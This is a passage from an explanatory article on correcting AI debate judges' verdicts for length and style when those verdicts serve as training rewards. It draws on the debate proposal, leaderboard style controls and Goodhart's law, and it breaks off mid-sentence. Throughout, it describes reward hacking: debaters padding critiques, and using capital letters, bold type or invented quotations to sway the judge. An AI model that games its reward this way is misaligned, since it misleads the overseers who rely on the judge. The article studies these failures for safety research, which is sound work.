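# Style-adjusted verdicts as a training reward for AI debaters

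## How debaters are trained and why verdicts are corrected for style

Debate is a method of training AI systems in which two of them answer a question, then take turns defending their own answer and attacking the other's. A judge, which may be a person but in training is usually another AI model, picks the winner, and both debaters learn from that verdict as their reward. Debate is meant to help supervise answers that nobody can easily check alone. A person who would never find the one false step in a very long proof may still be able to judge whether that step is false once an opponent points to it.

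The reward depends on the judge's verdict, and judges respond to style as well as merit. They tend to favour long, emphatic and heavily formatted texts. The people who run chatbot rankings have the same problem, and they correct for it by statistically estimating how much of a judge's preference comes from length and formatting, then removing that part. Applying the same correction to a debate verdict gives a style-adjusted verdict, which could replace the raw verdict in training debaters.

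### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game between two debaters. Both see a question, and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who wins, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so each debater tries to maximize its probability of winning.

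"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice replies that the traveller can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has no more arguments that it expects to change the judge's mind.

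The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical claim that could hold in some settings and fail in others. Where it holds, the best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. The design gives length no special role. A debate can be short because it follows a single line through the tree of possible arguments, and a debater wins by exposing one flawed point, however many other points the opponent has made. There was already concern in 2018 that judges might not follow this rule. If Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge may still be tempted to believe the emotionally convincing one.

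The experiment in the 2018 paper used images instead of language. Two players saw a picture of a handwritten digit. One had to argue for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge, an image classifier, saw only the six pixels they revealed. It classified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time with random pixels, while the player arguing for the correct digit won 88.9% of the debates. The players found their moves by search rather than by learning. The judge stayed fixed because training it alongside the players would have assumed knowledge of the truth, which debate is supposed to do without. Debate training with language models usually keeps the judge fixed as well.

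Assigning the sides, as in that experiment, makes it easy to count how often the honest debater wins. But the debaters never learn to choose an answer, so the result of interest is how often the judge picks the right side. In the original game, the debaters choose their own positions, and Irving and colleagues stressed that neither has to lie. In another arrangement, a proposer offers an answer, a critic attacks it, and the judge accepts or rejects it. In the holiday example, Alice would propose Alaska and Bob would only look for problems with it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) sets payoffs for this kind of arrangement. The first player's expected payoff is the probability that the verifier accepts, and the second player's is one minus that probability.

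When one debater proposes an answer and the other criticizes it, the proposer's answer is usually what matters after training. Someone planning a holiday wants a destination, not a debate about it, and Irving and colleagues noted that after training the game can stop once the answers are given. A judge who is swayed by style makes training less effective at improving those answers. If Alice proposes Alaska and the judge rejects it because Bob, the critic, wrote three emphatic paragraphs about the cold, Alice's reward has little to do with whether Alaska was a good answer, and she has less reason to propose better ones.

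### Rewards, policies and preference models

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The model writes a text, the text is given a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make texts with high rewards more likely. If the judge puts the chance that Alice is right at 35%, Alice's reward is 0.35 and Bob's is 0.65. The policy is the model in training, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to every text it might write next. Alice's policy assigns a probability to every possible reply to Bob's remark about Bali.

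The standard link between scores and preferences is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians developed for paired comparisons. Each side has a score *s*, and the probability that Bob beats Alice depends only on the difference:

$$P(\text{Bob beats Alice}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_{\text{Bob}}-s_{\text{Alice}})}}$$

A score lead of 0.62 gives Bob a 65% chance of winning. The difference in scores equals the log-odds of winning, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing. Separate influences add up on this scale, and corrections for style rely on that addition.

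Human judges are too slow and expensive to read every debate in a training run. Irving and colleagues therefore suggested training a second model to predict human verdicts and using it to judge most of the debates. Chatbot developers do something similar in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect pairs of answers, record which answer in each pair people preferred, and use the Bradley–Terry formula to fit a reward model whose scores reproduce those choices.

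Most such training also charges the policy for drifting away from the model it started as. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[R(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y* the text, *R* the reward and π the policy. The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, usually the model as it was before this training, and β sets the price of moving. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, start from the known solution of this problem: the best policy multiplies each text's original probability by exp(*R*/β) and rescales.

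A small calculation shows how strong that is. Suppose β = 0.1 and Bob was equally likely to write either of two replies before training. If one earns 0.1 more reward, it ends up about 2.7 times as likely as the other, and if it earns 0.5 more, about 148 times. This holds whether the extra reward came from a better objection or an extra paragraph. The calculation assumes Alice's behaviour is fixed, but in a real debate run it changes too. Some developers, including Yin, Fu and colleagues in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), set β to zero, which removes the brake altogether.

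Researchers call it reward hacking when training exploits an error in the reward in this way. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines it as training that moves the policy towards texts that raise a proxy but lower the true objective it stands in for, which nobody can measure directly. The most common form in the survey is the exploitation of writing style, above all length. Human raters find complex answers hard to assess and take length as a sign of thoroughness, the reward model learns this pattern from their ratings, and the policy learns to pad its answers. The equivalent for Bob would be to learn that calling Alaska a terrible choice four times in strong language wins more often than making a single sound objection.

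### How evaluators take style out of a score

The need for a style correction is well documented in settings where AI judges grade single models' answers without a debate. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that AI judges gave more weight to style than to factuality and safety, and that their preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge or instruction following.

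The usual remedy is a logistic regression, which models the log-odds of winning as a sum of terms:

$$\text{log-odds of winning} = \text{difference in quality} + \gamma \times \text{difference in style}$$

The evaluator fits this model to many past comparisons to estimate γ, then calculates what the result would have been with no style difference. When the style feature is length, γ is called the length coefficient. Bob's 65% in the earlier example is a lead of 0.62 in log-odds. To use invented figures, suppose Bob wrote 200 words more than Alice and each extra hundred words adds 0.40 to the log-odds with this judge. Length then added 0.80 to Bob's log-odds. Subtracting that leaves −0.18, or a 46% chance of winning, so the style-adjusted verdict goes narrowly to Alice.

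*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to AlpacaEval, a popular automatic test of chatbots. The tested model and a fixed baseline model both respond to 805 instructions, and a judge model gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the tested model's win rate. Length strongly affected this rate. The baseline scores 50% against itself by definition, but telling it to be concise lowered its win rate to 22.9%, and telling it to answer in as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3%.

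Their regression has a term for the model, a term for the difficulty of the instruction, and a length term of the form

$$\phi \cdot \tanh\!\left(\frac{\text{length of model's answer} - \text{length of baseline's answer}}{\text{standard deviation of that difference}}\right)$$

The tanh function flattens for large inputs, so the thousandth extra word counts for much less than the tenth. To get the corrected win rate, Dubois and colleagues delete the length term and average the probabilities that the rest of the regression predicts. The same two instructions then moved the baseline's corrected win rate only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a large public ranking based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98.

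The correction's designers found a weakness in it. A model's owner can cut almost all of its answers to a few characters, leaving at full length only those that are much better than the baseline's and about as long. Nearly all the losses then come from short answers, so the regression attributes them to length and predicts a high win rate at equal length. Applied to answers from GPT-4, this trick turned a raw win rate of 3.7% into a corrected one of 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues added a mild penalty on large length coefficients, which lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw one. The corrected rate also varies with length when no one is trying to game it. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a model that could write to a requested length had a corrected win rate between 23% and 29%, depending on the length requested.

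Chatbot Arena adopted a similar correction in August 2024. Visitors to the site compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one, and the site scores the models by fitting a Bradley–Terry regression to the votes. Style control, described in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), adds four features to that regression: the differences between the two answers in length, headers, bold text and lists. Each difference is divided by the two answers' total, so 20 extra tokens (the word pieces that language models process) count for a lot between answers of 20 and 40 tokens but for almost nothing between answers of 500 and 520.

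Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. The correction changed some models' rankings considerably, with Grok-2-mini falling from 6th to 18th, GPT-4o-mini falling from 6th to 11th, and Claude 3 Opus rising from 16th to 10th. When length was left out of the regression, the coefficient for lists was 0.111, presumably because answers with lists tend to be long. A style coefficient therefore depends on which other features are in the regression, and unmeasured features can still affect the score. LMSYS also warned that the analysis is observational. If step-by-step explanations make answers both longer and better, the regression cannot fully separate the two effects, and correcting for length may also remove some credit for quality.

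Both corrections are now routine. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site still ranks models by Bradley–Terry with extra features for style control, and Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards with and without style control. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji and emotional tone to the features. Scale AI's 2025 *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a competing leaderboard that corrects for length, formatting and the time an answer takes to load. Length-controlled AlpacaEval remains a standard benchmark in training research, and Yin and colleagues used it in 2026 as one of their two main measures of conversational quality.

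### Two corrections after training

Recent work has also applied such corrections to models just trained with reinforcement learning or related methods. Again, each model wrote its answers without an opponent.

Matrenok and colleagues trained chat models on scores from a reward model called ArmoRM. Its makers had built in a counterweight to verbosity, but it still favoured length on conversations unlike those in its own training data. Matrenok and colleagues therefore also reported a length-controlled reward. For each prompt they took a sample of answers from the reference model and computed the mean and standard deviation of their lengths (μ and σ with subscript *L*) and the standard deviation of their rewards (σ with subscript *R*). They then fitted a straight line relating reward to length, both in these standardized units, across the trained model's own answers. With *k* as the slope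 of that line, the corrected reward is

$$R_{\text{LC}} = R - k\,\frac{L-\mu_L}{\sigma_L}\,\sigma_R$$

Unlike the AlpacaEval correction, which yields one number per model, this one gives each text a corrected score, as a training reward must. The slope is fitted separately for each trained model, so the corrected reward has no linear relation to length across that model's evaluation answers. The correction was large enough to separate two methods that were nearly level. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on one of the two datasets, the paper's own method scored 0.1972 on the raw reward and a rival, SimPO, scored 0.1976. On the corrected reward, the paper's method led by 0.2005 to 0.1975.

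Yin and colleagues trained several copies of a small Qwen model, some with a checker that rewarded correct answers and some with a reward model that scored the whole response. They tested the copies on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts with an AI judge. The copy trained only on open-ended chat prompts with the reward model had a win rate of 79.4%, against 64.2% for the copy trained on mathematics with the checker. It also wrote longer answers, averaging 1,062 tokens against 861. Style control lowered the win rates of the runs with open-ended prompts by 2.4 to 2.9 points but did not change the order of the models. After the adjustment, the chat-trained copy had a win rate of 77.0% and the mathematics copy 62.8%, so the measured style features accounted for only a small part of the chat-trained copy's lead.

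Neither study used the corrected score as the training reward. Matrenok and colleagues came closest, using it to help choose among finished versions of a model, but every version had been trained on uncorrected scores. Dubois and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that their correction could be used in RLHF itself, but left that to future work. In an evaluation, Bob has already written his 200 extra words, and the regression only has to estimate how much they affected the judge's verdict. When the corrected score is the reward, it also influences what Bob learns to write. If the correction subtracts too little for length, training still pushes him to write more, and if it subtracts too much, he can raise his score by leaving out an objection that the judge needed to hear.

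## Theory: what debaters learn when the corrected score is the target

The corrections used by AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena give one score per model, but a training reward has to distinguish between two texts by the same debater. The simplest such reward is the judge's verdict on each debate minus the part that the regression attributes to length.

### A reward for one debate

Let *p* be the probability the judge gives Bob of winning, and let *d* be Bob's length minus Alice's, in hundreds of words. The trainer subtracts an estimated length coefficient, written with a hat, for each unit of *d*, and converts the result back into a probability:

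$$R_{\text{Bob}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell-\hat\gamma d)}},\qquad \ell=\log\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad R_{\text{Alice}}=1-R_{\text{Bob}}$$

The judge's actual sensitivity to length is γ without the hat. If the two are equal, extra words as such earn nothing.

The formula needs a graded verdict. If the judge only names a winner, *p* is 0 or 1, the log-odds are infinite, and no deduction for length can change them. To get a graded verdict from a language model, the trainer can use the probability it assigns to each side winning, or ask it several times and use the share of votes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model to play both proposer and critic on mathematics problems. They sampled eight verdicts per debate, and Alice's reward was the share of votes she won. They did not correct those votes for length, but a trainer could.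 Unanimous votes would still need smoothing. Adding half a vote to each side turns eight to nil into 94%, or log-odds of 2.83, from which a length term can be subtracted. Eight votes also give a noisy estimate. In an evenly matched debate, the share has a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points.

Debates between a proposer and a critic raise a further problem because the two roles call for different lengths. Suppose Alice's solution takes 900 words and Bob's critique takes 100. With a coefficient of 0.4, the formula adds 3.2 to Bob's log-odds and turns an even debate into a 96% win for him. This correction is right only if the judge gave Alice that much credit for the length of her solution. A coefficient estimated by comparing critiques with other critiques is not evidence that the judge did. It is safer to measure each debater's length against the usual length for that role.

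### What debaters learn from a wrong coefficient

The figures in this example are invented. A judge adds 0.4 to a debater's log-odds for every 100 extra words, whatever they contain. Bob starts level with Alice and can lengthen his critique of her Alaska proposal in two ways. He can add 300 words of padding, which gain him 1.2 log-odds through length alone. Or he can add 200 words explaining that the lodge she recommends is closed that month, which gain him 0.6 on merit and 0.8 through length. The table gives Bob's reward for each choice.

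| Coefficient subtracted, per 100 words | 300 words of padding | 200 useful words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 77% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 57% | 69% |
| 0.4 (correct) | 50% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 60% |
| 0.7 | 29% | 50% |

Without a correction, padding raises Bob's reward almost as much as a real objection does. With a correction of 0.3, padding still raises it a little. At 0.5, padding lowers his reward, but he also gets less for the useful explanation than it deserves. At 0.7, the explanation adds nothing to his reward, so he has no reason to tell the judge that the lodge is closed.

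In general, if 100 words carry *m* log-odds of merit, writing them changes Bob's corrected log-odds by

$$m+\gamma-\hat\gamma$$

The difference between the two coefficients is the remaining length effect. If it is positive, Bob can raise his score by adding words with no merit. If it is negative, he gains by leaving out anything whose merit per 100 words is less than the size of that effect.

Even an error of 0.1 in the coefficient matters when Bob chooses the length. At a coefficient of 0.3, 300 words of padding lift him to 57% and 1,000 words lift him to 73%, and the formula doesn't limit how much he can add. Even the rise to 57% is enough to change his behaviour. With the KL setting used earlier (β = 0.1), training on a reward 0.07 higher roughly doubles the probability of the padded text relative to the short one. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the strength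 of a length correction in single-model training and found drift in both directions.

### Separating length from quality

A trainer could easily arrive at a coefficient of 0.7 for this judge by mistake. Suppose the trainer estimates it from past debates in which critics wrote more when they had found a real error, so that each extra 100 words came with 0.3 log-odds of merit on average. A regression of the verdict on length alone adds this 0.3 to the judge's length bias of 0.4 and gives 0.7. The regression fits the data well and predicts verdicts accurately, but using its coefficient to correct the reward removes the 0.3 log-odds per 100 words that Bob should earn for explaining errors.

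A length bias can also favour short texts. Li and colleagues used one model to predict whether a mathematics solution was correct, and rewarded another model with the first model's score. The average score fell from 0.88 for the shortest tenth of solutions to 0.13 for those that hit the length limit. Much of this fall was justified, since accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.14. But the score also fell with length among correct solutions, from 0.92 to 0.61 before the limit, and among incorrect ones, from 0.37 to 0.17. Only the fall within each group was a length bias. A correction fitted to the overall trend would have given long wrong answers a large bonus.

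Their remedy was to hold correctness fixed. They took 512 solutions whose correctness they knew and sorted them into ten groups by length. In each group, they calculated how far above or below the average for all correct solutions the correct ones scored, did the same for the incorrect ones, and averaged the two deviations. Subtracting this average from the scores in the group removes the typical effect of length but keeps the gap between correct and incorrect solutions. Some effect of length remained. On a larger sample, the correlation between score and length went from −0.58 to −0.26 among correct solutions, and from −0.32 to +0.22 among incorrect ones, so longer incorrect solutions tended to score higher after the correction.

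For debates, the equivalent is to compare long and short critiques of answers known to be wrong, and separately of answers known to be right. This requires questions with known answers, which may not resemble the questions debate is meant for. It is also only a partial fix, because among critiques that correctly reject Alice's answer, the longer ones may still explain the error better, and the regression will again attribute the effect of the better explanation to length. It would be cleaner to run an experiment in which a model lengthens a critique without adding content, and to measure how far the judge's log-odds move.

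Past data alone cannot show whether rewarding a behaviour will lead to real improvement, and the formal reason comes from strategic classification, the study of how people change their behaviour to get a better decision from an algorithm. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, treat each such change as an intervention in a causal model. The change is improvement if it raises the true quality that the algorithm is meant to predict, and gaming if it changes only the prediction. Their example is a company that screens programmers by their open-source contributions. If contributing makes people better programmers, rewarding it improves the applicants. If good programmers merely happen to contribute more, applicants will add contributions without getting better. The company's past data may look the same in both cases.

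Miller and colleagues' main theorem shows that designing decision rules that reliably produce improvement is at least as hard as working out causes, which observational data cannot settle in general. Suppose we know which variables in a system are directly linked but not which way the causation runs, and that changing a cause can always improve its effect. Then we could find every direction by using a procedure for designing such rules once per link. Miller and colleagues stress that this does not prove the task intractable, since experiments can reveal causes. To choose a length coefficient that rewards improvement, the trainer has to know what happens to the quality of a critique when Bob makes it longer.

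Length is hard to interpret in this framework because a longer critique may contain a better explanation or only repetition. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) points out that the standard theory assumes true outcomes stay the same when people change their features. Under that assumption, every extra word would be gaming. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) describes the more realistic case, in which one visible feature has two hidden sources and only one of them affects the true outcome.

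Miller and colleagues also show that rewarding a feature with no causal effect on quality can still lead to improvement if the easiest way to increase that feature also raises quality. If Bob's easiest way to fill 200 words were to find another real flaw in the Alaska plan, rewarding length would make his critiques better. But a language model can easily fill the space by repeating itself, so rewarding length is unlikely to improve critiques in debate.

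### Why the coefficient goes out of date

An experiment with padding would give the right coefficient for the texts in the experiment, but training then changes the texts. In *ODIN*, a study of length in single-model training, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) considered calculating a length penalty from the covariance between reward and length. They noted that this covariance can change constantly as the model's output changes, and instead made the penalty a constant tuned by hand.

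This problem is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, all of which can affect a corrected verdict.

- **Regressional.** The measure equals the goal plus random error, so choosing the highest scores also selects for lucky errors. If the judge's votes are noisy, the critiques with the best corrected verdicts are on average somewhat worse than they look. No imperfect measure avoids this.
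- **Extremal.** Optimization reaches values at which the old relationship no longer holds. A coefficient estimated on critiques of 50 to 200 words may be badly wrong at 1,000.
- **Causal.** Someone acts on the measure without affecting the goal. Bob makes his critique longer because long critiques used to win, but they won because they contained more.
- **Adversarial.** Another party with different aims exploits the choice of measure. Bob could look for whatever moves the judge and is missing from the regression, such as capital letters or invented quotations.

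Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, applied these categories to single models trained against a reward model, and used answer length to illustrate two of them. Under extremal Goodhart, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model keeps rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. Under causal Goodhart, informative answers happen to be long, and training produces length without information. In their experiments, a larger reward model supplied the "true" reward, which first rose and then fell as training went on. The simplest form of regressional Goodhart, with independent, normally distributed noise, cannot explain the fall, because the true reward would keep rising with the measured one, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues expected extremal Goodhart to be mainly responsible, and thought their models were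 too weak to produce the adversarial kind.

The severity of the damage depends on the largest errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the form depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between goal and measure, and that long tails favour the strong form. A length correction can shrink the typical gap and still leave rare texts that fool the judge completely, and training searches for such texts. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) notes that Manheim and Garrabrant's categories are not fully formal, so they are better for finding possible failures than for predicting their size.

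The AlpacaEval formula has an extremal weakness because its tanh term reaches 96% of its maximum at two standard deviations. If the judge's preference for length does not level off at the same point, Bob can keep improving his chance of winning by adding words, with almost no further correction to his score.

The obvious response is to re-estimate the coefficient during training. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses this kind of loop, in which a model's predictions change the data it will next be fitted to. It defines two properties, and a model can have one without the other. A model is performatively stable if refitting it to the data it produces returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is measured on the data it would itself produce.

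Their convergence theorem compares how strongly the data react with how firmly the loss function pins down the best fit. Let ε be the largest distance the data distribution moves per unit change in the model's parameters. Let *m* be the minimum curvature of the loss, and *K* a bound on how quickly its gradient changes. Repeated refitting converges to a single stable point if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{m}{K}$$

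If the condition fails, refitting may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than a half and 0 otherwise, so the fitted prediction alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction. As *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) explains, performative prediction replaces assumptions about people's aims with an assumption that their behaviour changes smoothly. That assumption is doubtful for debaters. They do best to pad as much as possible when the coefficient is slightly too low and not at all when it is slightly too high, so a tiny change in the coefficient can produce a huge change in the texts. A KL penalty makes the change more gradual, but only slightly if the penalty is weak.

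Even if the coefficient converges, it can be wrong. Suppose the trainer refits it by plain regression after each stage of training. A higher coefficient stops padding from raising the score, so the critiques that stay long are increasingly those with more substance, and the regression attributes more of their merit to length. As an invented example, if each new estimate is 0.4 plus half the previous one, then starting from no correction the estimates are 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, rising towards 0.8. At 0.8, refitting no longer changes the coefficient, and it correctly predicts verdicts on the debates that result from training with it, but it is twice the judge's real sensitivity to length.

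This example follows the model in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026), where each outcome combines a fixed signal with feedback from the last prediction. The fixed signal here is the judge's own 0.4. Hardt proves that with a large enough penalty on large predictions, refitting converges to a multiple of the fixed signal, even under strong feedback. The multiple matters for a length correction, though it is unimportant for many other purposes. With a penalty weight of 1, the estimate in this example would be 0.27, and Bob would again gain from padding.

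Hardt also gives a way to recover the signal itself. The estimate changes first by 0.4 and then by 0.2, so the feedback is 0.2/0.4, or one half. Subtracting half of the old estimate from the new one gives 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, the correct coefficient. Hardt shows that, without further assumptions, this method fails when the feedback varies over time, as it probably does when debaters keep discovering new ways to write.

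There is a better theoretical case for frequently refitting the model that replaces the judge. Gao and colleagues calculated, under simplifying assumptions they had not tested, that training a new reward model at each of *k* stages raises the final true reward by an amount proportional to log *k*. Refitting achieves this by reducing extremal errors, but it does not reduce regressional ones.

### What changes when there are two players

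So far Alice's text has been fixed, as if only Bob were in training, but in a debate she learns too. The corrected rewards always sum to 1, because any amount subtracted from Bob's reward is added to Alice's. Kenton and colleagues, whose uncorrected rewards also sum to 1, note that changing the sum from zero to another constant does not change a game's equilibria. Irving and colleagues' case for debate relies on this structure, in which one side can gain only at the other's expense.

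This arrangement is weak because only the difference in length counts. If Alice and Bob each add 1,000 words, *d* does not change, so neither is penalized, and the judge has 2,000 more words to read. If the coefficient is too low, each debater does better by writing more, whatever the other does, so both write as much as the system permits and neither gains an advantage. Even the correct coefficient only removes the reward for padding and does not penalize taking up the judge's attention, so Bob will add 100 words for the tiniest gain in merit.

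Chatbot Arena's version of the length feature would make this worse in training. It divides the difference in length by the combined length, so the penalty for each extra word shrinks as the debate gets longer.

A penalty on Bob's own length does restrain him when both sides expand. The table compares it with the alternatives, using a penalty of 0.10 per 100 words.

| Bob's reward | Sum of Alice's and Bob's rewards | Cost to Bob if both add 300 words |
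|---|---|---|
| Corrected for the length difference | 1 | None |
| Chance of winning minus a charge for every word | 1 minus the charge | 0.30 |
| Chance of winning minus a charge for words above a limit | 1 minus any charge | None below the limit, up to 0.30 above it |
| 1 if the corrected verdict favours Bob, otherwise 0 | 1 | None |

Bob writes after reading Alice's text, so she can influence how much he needs to say. Because he is penalized for length, an error that takes 300 words to expose is safer for her than one that takes 30, which gives her a reason to make her mistakes complicated. The game is also no longer constant-sum, so the standard results for zero-sum games do not apply directly. Losing the constant sum would be harmless if the debaters wrote at the same time. The trainer could then raise Alice's reward by the amount of Bob's penalty, which would restore the constant sum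 without changing her best strategy, since she could not influence his length.

**A fixed penalty per word** is simple and doesn't require estimating the effect of length in each debate. In the worked example, 0.10 per 100 words is just enough to stop padding at any stage, because the 0.4 log-odds gained from 100 words of padding never adds more than 0.10 to a probability. The useful 200 words are still worth including in an even debate, where they raise Bob's chance from 50% to 80% for a penalty of 0.20. But in a one-sided debate where the judge gives Bob only a 5% chance, the same explanation raises it to 18%, so he gains 0.13 and loses 0.20. He scores higher by saying nothing, even though this is where the judge is most mistaken. A correction in log-odds avoids this problem because a sound point raises the corrected verdict from any starting probability.

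**A penalty above a length limit** does not affect short objections. Kenton and colleagues applied one, proportional to the excess, to critiques and rebuttals but not to Alice's solutions. Below the limit the judge's bias is uncorrected, so a critic with a sound 100-word objection and a 150-word limit will add 50 words of padding. In the example, this moves an otherwise even debate to 55% in the critic's favor. The limit also caps what Bob can gain, since 150 words of pure padding take him from 50% to 65% at most. This makes the penalty less sensitive to a wrong or outdated coefficient than any correction that needs one. However, it penalizes objections that cannot be explained in 150 words.

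**A capped reward** limits the benefit of a high score instead of the length of the text. Chen, Zhu and colleagues describe the common version, which clips the reward model's score at fixed upper and lower limits. This removes the incentive to raise an already high score by hacking, but they found that too tight a cap also stopped the model from learning from better answers. Li and colleagues gave a reward of 1 if the length-corrected score exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise, so extra length adds no reward once the score has passed the threshold.

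The same rule would work less well in a close debate. With a coefficient of 0.3, padding lifts Bob from 50% to 57%. This earns him an extra 0.07 under the graded reward, but under a threshold at 50% it can turn a loss into a win and earn him 1. Li and colleagues' scoring model put most solutions near 0 or 1, well away from the threshold, but two evenly matched debaters may often be close to it. The threshold can also become outdated during training. In the single-model runs, it was set so that the share of solutions rewarded matched the share that were correct. At the start, the share rewarded was 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points higher than the share correct. After 300 steps, the gap was 4.5 to 5.4 points, although the scoring model ranked solutions as well as before.

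### Whether an opponent can expose padding

A defender of plain debate could reply that style adjustment is unnecessary because Alice already has a strong incentive to tell the judge that Bob's critique repeats one point four times. If refuting a lie is easier than telling one, exposing padding should be easier still, and Bob will learn that padding doesn't help him win.

For this to work, Alice must have a turn after Bob's. She does not have one in the basic arrangement of proposal, critique and verdict. Adding a rebuttal gives her one, but then no one can expose padding in the rebuttal, and the same is true of whichever speech comes last.

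The judge must also be able to undo a preference it has already formed. In the worked example, Bob's 300 words of padding are worth 1.2 log-odds. If Alice's complaint takes off only 0.8, Bob still gains by padding. The judge must also be able to tell a true complaint from a false one. Suppose any accusation of padding, true or false, takes 1.2 off Bob's log-odds. He no longer gains by padding, but his 200 useful words about the lodge now bring him only to 55%, down from 80%. Alice will make the accusation every time, and Bob will learn that explanations are hardly worth writing. The counter-argument therefore works only if the judge can recognize whether a passage Alice points to adds anything, then discount it by the right amount. Many judges may manage the first part, since repetition is easy to see once someone mentions it. Discounting correctly is harder, and the evidence that AI judges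 favour length gives little reason to assume they can do it.

Kenton and colleagues' debate runs offer a partial test. In preliminary runs without word limits, the critic soon won almost every debate by being verbose, but these runs do not show what a rebuttal would have achieved. In a separate experiment, the researchers added a rebuttal and weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than fifty words. With this judge, verdicts stayed closer to the truth over training and Alice's solutions were more accurate when she could answer Bob's critique than when she could not. With the standard judge, preliminary runs showed no advantage from the extra turn.

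This is evidence that a reply can help a weak judge, but weaker evidence that a reply makes length control unnecessary, because the set-up limited the length of both critiques and rebuttals. Alice adopted bold type, capital letters and accusations of her own rather than using her turn mainly to point out Bob's stylistic tricks.

Another experiment suggests that the judge may not always recognize a justified complaint. Kenton and colleagues trained Bob on fixed solutions and rewarded him for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether that meant defending Alice's answer or attacking it. He improved slowly. When they rewarded him for classifying the solutions himself, he learned to do so accurately, so lack of knowledge did not explain his slow progress. They suggest that the judge was too stubborn or its feedback too noisy. If a debater who knows the right answer struggles to convince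 this judge of it, Alice cannot count on convincing it that Bob is padding.

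## Experiments with a length term in the reward

In the most careful tests of a length term in the reward, a single model writes an answer and a reward model or judge scores it, with no opponent to reply. These experiments can show what a model learns to write when the reward for length is too high or too low, but not how two debaters would adapt to each other.

### How much of the early gains came from length

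In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama model with RLHF on three sets of preferences: human ratings of answers to general questions, upvotes on technical answers from Stack Exchange, and conversations in which a model had written both a helpful and a deliberately unhelpful reply. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on the general questions, from 203 to 257 on the technical questions, and from 59 to 94 in the conversations.

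To find out how much of the rise in reward came from length, they sorted answers from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how far the reward had risen within each bin. The rise within bins accounted for 2% of the total on general questions, 27% in conversations and 53% on technical questions. The rest came from writing longer answers. The 2% is rough, because few answers to general questions were as short after training as before. With a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the lengths before and after training closer together, the share was 15%.

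They then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

$$R(y)=1-\left|\frac{\text{length of }y}{L}-1\right|$$

Here *L* is a target length, between 120 and 250 tokens depending on the data. AI judges compared the trained model's answers with those the model gave before this training.

| Win rate against the starting model | General questions | Technical questions | Conversations |
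|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Trained on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Trained on length alone, no KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of eight answers from the starting model | 48% | 57% | 52% |

Training on length alone worked about as well as training on the reward model. The AI judges' preference for long answers cannot fully explain this, because on general questions the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the model trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive text, so the model reached its target by adding description. Their explanation fits Miller and colleagues' point that rewarding a feature can help when the easiest way to increase it also raises quality. It also suggests that setting the KL penalty to zero makes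 padding more likely.

Singhal and colleagues also tried a length penalty:

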